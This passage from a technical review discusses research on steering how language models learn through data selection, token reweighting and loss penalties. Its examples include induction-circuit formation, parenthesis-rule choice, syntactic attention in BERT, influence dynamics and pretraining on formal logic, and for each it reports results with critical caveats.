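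As a control, the same models were trained without selection on the same 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. Selection raised average accuracy on nine tests, mostly of mathematics, from 21.6 to 38.1 per cent for the smaller model and from 55.8 to 66.2 per cent for the larger one. On two standard mathematics tests, selective training reached the control's accuracy five to ten times faster.

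These gains are large, but the control had no access to the curated mathematics, which influenced the selective run through the reference model. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of selecting tokens from the effect of having information about good mathematical text. Without high-quality reference data, the method improved results by at most 3.3 per cent on average. The original advantage also shrank to 6.2 and 2.7 points when Lin and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on the same 69,000 worked solutions and tested them on a somewhat different set of problems. Some of that advantage may have come from habits of presentation that the control could learn quickly.

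Lin and colleagues steered the model towards a chosen subject, which goes further than lowering average loss. But mathematics tests draw on many abilities, and the experiment was not designed to identify which ones changed.

### Targeting the induction circuit

*Patterning* starts from an internal structure and works back to the training data that should produce it. The method arranges susceptibilities, the heads' responses to changes in the data, in a matrix χ with one row per head and one column per token. A small change dh in the weights of the tokens then changes the measurements of the heads by

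dμ = χ dh.

To find the data for a desired change dμ, one has to solve this equation in the other direction:

dh = χ⁺ dμ.

Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. It gives the smallest change in the data that produces the desired response or, if no change does, comes as close as possible. Singular value decomposition splits χ into modes, each linking a pattern of tokens v to a pattern of heads u with strength σ. Moving the heads by one unit along u requires a change of 1/σ in the data along v, so a mode of strength 0.1 requires a change of 10. The equation is accurate only for small changes, so weak modes are hard to control. If no mode moves the heads in the desired direction, reweighting these tokens cannot achieve the target.

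In the main language experiment, the researchers targeted the induction circuit. Baker and colleagues had found that the second component of the susceptibilities separates this circuit from the other heads, so the researchers reweighted tokens according to the matching data pattern. They trained the same two-layer language model used in the LLC studies, with about 3 million parameters, and multiplied the loss on the selected tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They trained four models for each weighting.

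With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed sooner and had higher prefix-matching scores. Models trained normally had one or sometimes two induction heads, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Changing the weight therefore controlled the formation of a specific structure, in the predicted direction at every weight, which makes it unlikely that the second component was an accidental by-product of the measurement.

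However, the experiment hardly tested the inversion, because the formula for a single target mode reduces to using that mode's own data pattern, and the researchers set the weights by hand. The selected tokens were mostly repetitions of earlier pairs, which a simple search can find, as in Şahin and colleagues' experiment on copying. The heads formed earlier at higher weights, whereas Aoyama and colleagues found that extra repetition did not significantly change when induction heads began to form. Part of this difference may come from how each study measured the start.

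### Choosing between two rules

*Patterning* includes a harder test, in which two solutions fit the training data equally well. Small transformers had to classify strings of parentheses as correctly or incorrectly nested. The training data left out strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. A model could get every training example right by either checking the nesting or comparing the two counts. Testing it on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because only a model that checks nesting rejects them.

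Since both rules fit equally well, the free-energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC. The researchers measured how each training string affected the LLC of models that had learned each rule. Strings like (())())), which are correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, raised the LLC of the nesting solution but not the counting solution. Adding more such strings should therefore favour counting. Another group of strings, which had nearly equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but were mostly out of order, seemed likely to favour nesting.

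One hundred models were trained on each version of the data. Models trained on the original data rejected the badly ordered test strings 31 per cent of the time on average. Adding the almost-nested strings lowered this rate to 0.4 per cent, and every model learned to count. Adding the almost-equal strings instead raised the rate to 50 per cent. Both rules give the same answer on all the added strings, so the new data did not simply contradict the rule that became less common.

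The second result matched the prediction about which rule would become more common, but not the predicted mechanism. The almost-equal strings were supposed to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but they lowered the LLC of both solutions, especially nesting.

There may also be a simpler explanation without the LLC. In an almost-nested string, the order goes wrong only at the end, so a partly trained model gets little practice at detecting bad order. In an almost-equal string, the order is wrong for much of its length while the counts are close, so order is the clearer clue. Researchers could look for strings on which the two explanations make opposite predictions.

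### Suppressing syntactic attention

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) changed the training objective instead of the data for BERT, a transformer that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads learn to link words that are grammatically connected, such as a verb and its object. The heads acquired this syntactic attention abruptly, during a steep drop in loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Scores on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, began to rise soon afterwards.

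This order suggests that grammar depends on syntactic attention, but across runs with different random seeds, the models with more of it did not do better. To test for a causal link, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically connected words).

For each connected pair, the term uses the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. The models had 12 layers and had processed about 13 billion tokens after 100,000 steps. The table gives averages over three runs. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tests run on the models after fine-tuning.

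| Syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised until step 3,000 | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Penalising syntactic attention throughout training prevented the abrupt rise in BLiMP scores. This is much stronger evidence that the rise depends on syntactic attention than the order of events in unmodified runs. The intervention also complements ablation, because removing a head from a trained model cannot show whether the model needed that head to learn. The penalised models still scored 0.67 on BLiMP, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so they learned a good deal of grammar by other means.

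However, besides stopping heads from specialising, the penalty discourages any head from attending strongly to the related words, which often contain the information needed to get the grammar right. The model's grammar might therefore get worse because this information is harder to reach, even if specialised heads aren't necessary.

Briefly suppressing syntactic attention with a penalty slightly improved the loss, though the improvement was no longer significant in longer runs. Chen and colleagues suggest that the suppression gave the models time to learn an alternative strategy that syntactic attention normally outcompetes. Timing mattered more when the penalty lasted longer. The loss of the suppressed models had its own early drop at around step 6,000, and lifting the penalty during that drop produced the worst models on every measure. After more prolonged suppression, the usual spike in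 syntactic attention did not occur. What a model had already learned could therefore determine whether it acquired syntactic attention later.

### When an example matters

The value of a training example can change from positive to negative during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) showed this in a two-layer linear network of the kind that Saxe and colleagues solved. As the network learned the features of eight objects, it first separated animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally one mammal from another.

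Early in training, the example "dog" helped the network learn about "sparrow" because both are animals. It became harmful once the network was learning to distinguish mammals from birds. According to the solvable theory, this change happens because dog and sparrow pull the animal–plant mode in the same direction but the mammal–bird mode in opposite directions, and the network learns the two modes at different times.

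Lee and colleagues confirmed this by retraining the network without "dog", either for the whole run or for only 100 of its 10,000 epochs (passes through the data). Removing it around epoch 3,000 harmed learning about "cat" the most, while removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. A single influence score for the whole run would combine these opposite effects and could be near zero.

They also estimated influence without retraining, using the negative covariance between the losses on two examples when the parameters vary at random:

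influence of i on j = −Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j).

Susceptibilities use the same idea for heads. If a Bayesian learner is moving between two solutions, the covariance includes a term

π(1 − π) d_i d_j,

where π is the probability of one solution, and d_i and d_j are the differences in loss between the two solutions on each example. If both differences are 2 nats, this term is 1 when the solutions are equally likely and 0.36 when one has a probability of 0.9. SLT therefore predicts that influence can peak in the middle of a transition.

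The estimates peaked at the transitions and resembled the retraining results, but Lee and colleagues had chosen the sampling settings that gave the best match. The peaks are also weak evidence for SLT in particular, because any theory in which losses drop over a short period would predict similar ones. An exact calculation for the linear network produced them without any Bayesian jump. If an example makes a mode slightly stronger, the network learns that mode slightly earlier, and this changes the loss most while the loss is falling quickly.

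In Pythia-14M, the estimated influence between repeated patterns began to change at about step 128 and peaked at around step 30,000. Lee and colleagues then trained a similar model with checkpoints every 100 steps. The attention scores of the future induction heads began to rise just before the estimated influence did, so measuring influence did not detect the heads any earlier than measuring their attention scores.

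They also intervened in a language model's training and found that giving repeated patterns more weight when the induction circuit was beginning to form sped up its formation significantly more than doing so earlier. This extends the control shown in *Patterning* from the choice of data to its timing. It also fits the earlier evidence that the circuit's parts have to develop before copying becomes useful.

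### Training on logic before language

All these interventions take place while a model is learning its main task. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) tested in *Logic Before Language* whether data the model sees before then still matters much later. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic. The model had to predict the next step of a derivation, such as "Q" from "P implies Q" and "P". They then discarded the parts of the network tied to the logical symbols, kept the rest, and trained the model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text.

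Cheng and colleagues compared the model trained first on logic with three controls. One had no preparatory training, one had trained first on bracket languages, and one had trained first on procedures such as sorting. They tested all four on 17 of the simple and composite tasks from Liu and colleagues' study of learning order. The logic-trained model finished with an average accuracy of 87.4 per cent, compared with 80.3 for brackets, 77.3 for no preparation and 76.8 for procedures. It reached 80 per cent with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the model with no preparation.

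The 36-billion-token figure is less reliable than the final gap because it depends on a threshold, which is sensitive to fluctuations in the scores. The unprepared model ended below 80 per cent, so it must have reached that level earlier and then slipped back. The choice of tasks also favoured the prepared models, because Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one prepared model reached 80 per cent. On BLiMP, all four models levelled off at similar scores within the first 25 billion tokens.

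The logic-trained model's final average loss was only about 0.01 nats below that of the unprepared model and equal to that of the model trained on brackets, which did 7 points worse on the tasks. Du and colleagues found that average loss predicts test scores, but their models all had the same kind of training data. Early data can apparently weaken that relationship.

The controls show that not all symbolic training would have helped as much. They do not identify what the model learned from the derivations, which require tracking variables, applying rules and copying symbols from the prompt. Copying alone seems unlikely to explain the benefit, since the sorting task also requires copying and did not help. Removing these demands from the derivations one at a time, with the amount of data fixed, would show which ones the later skills depend on.
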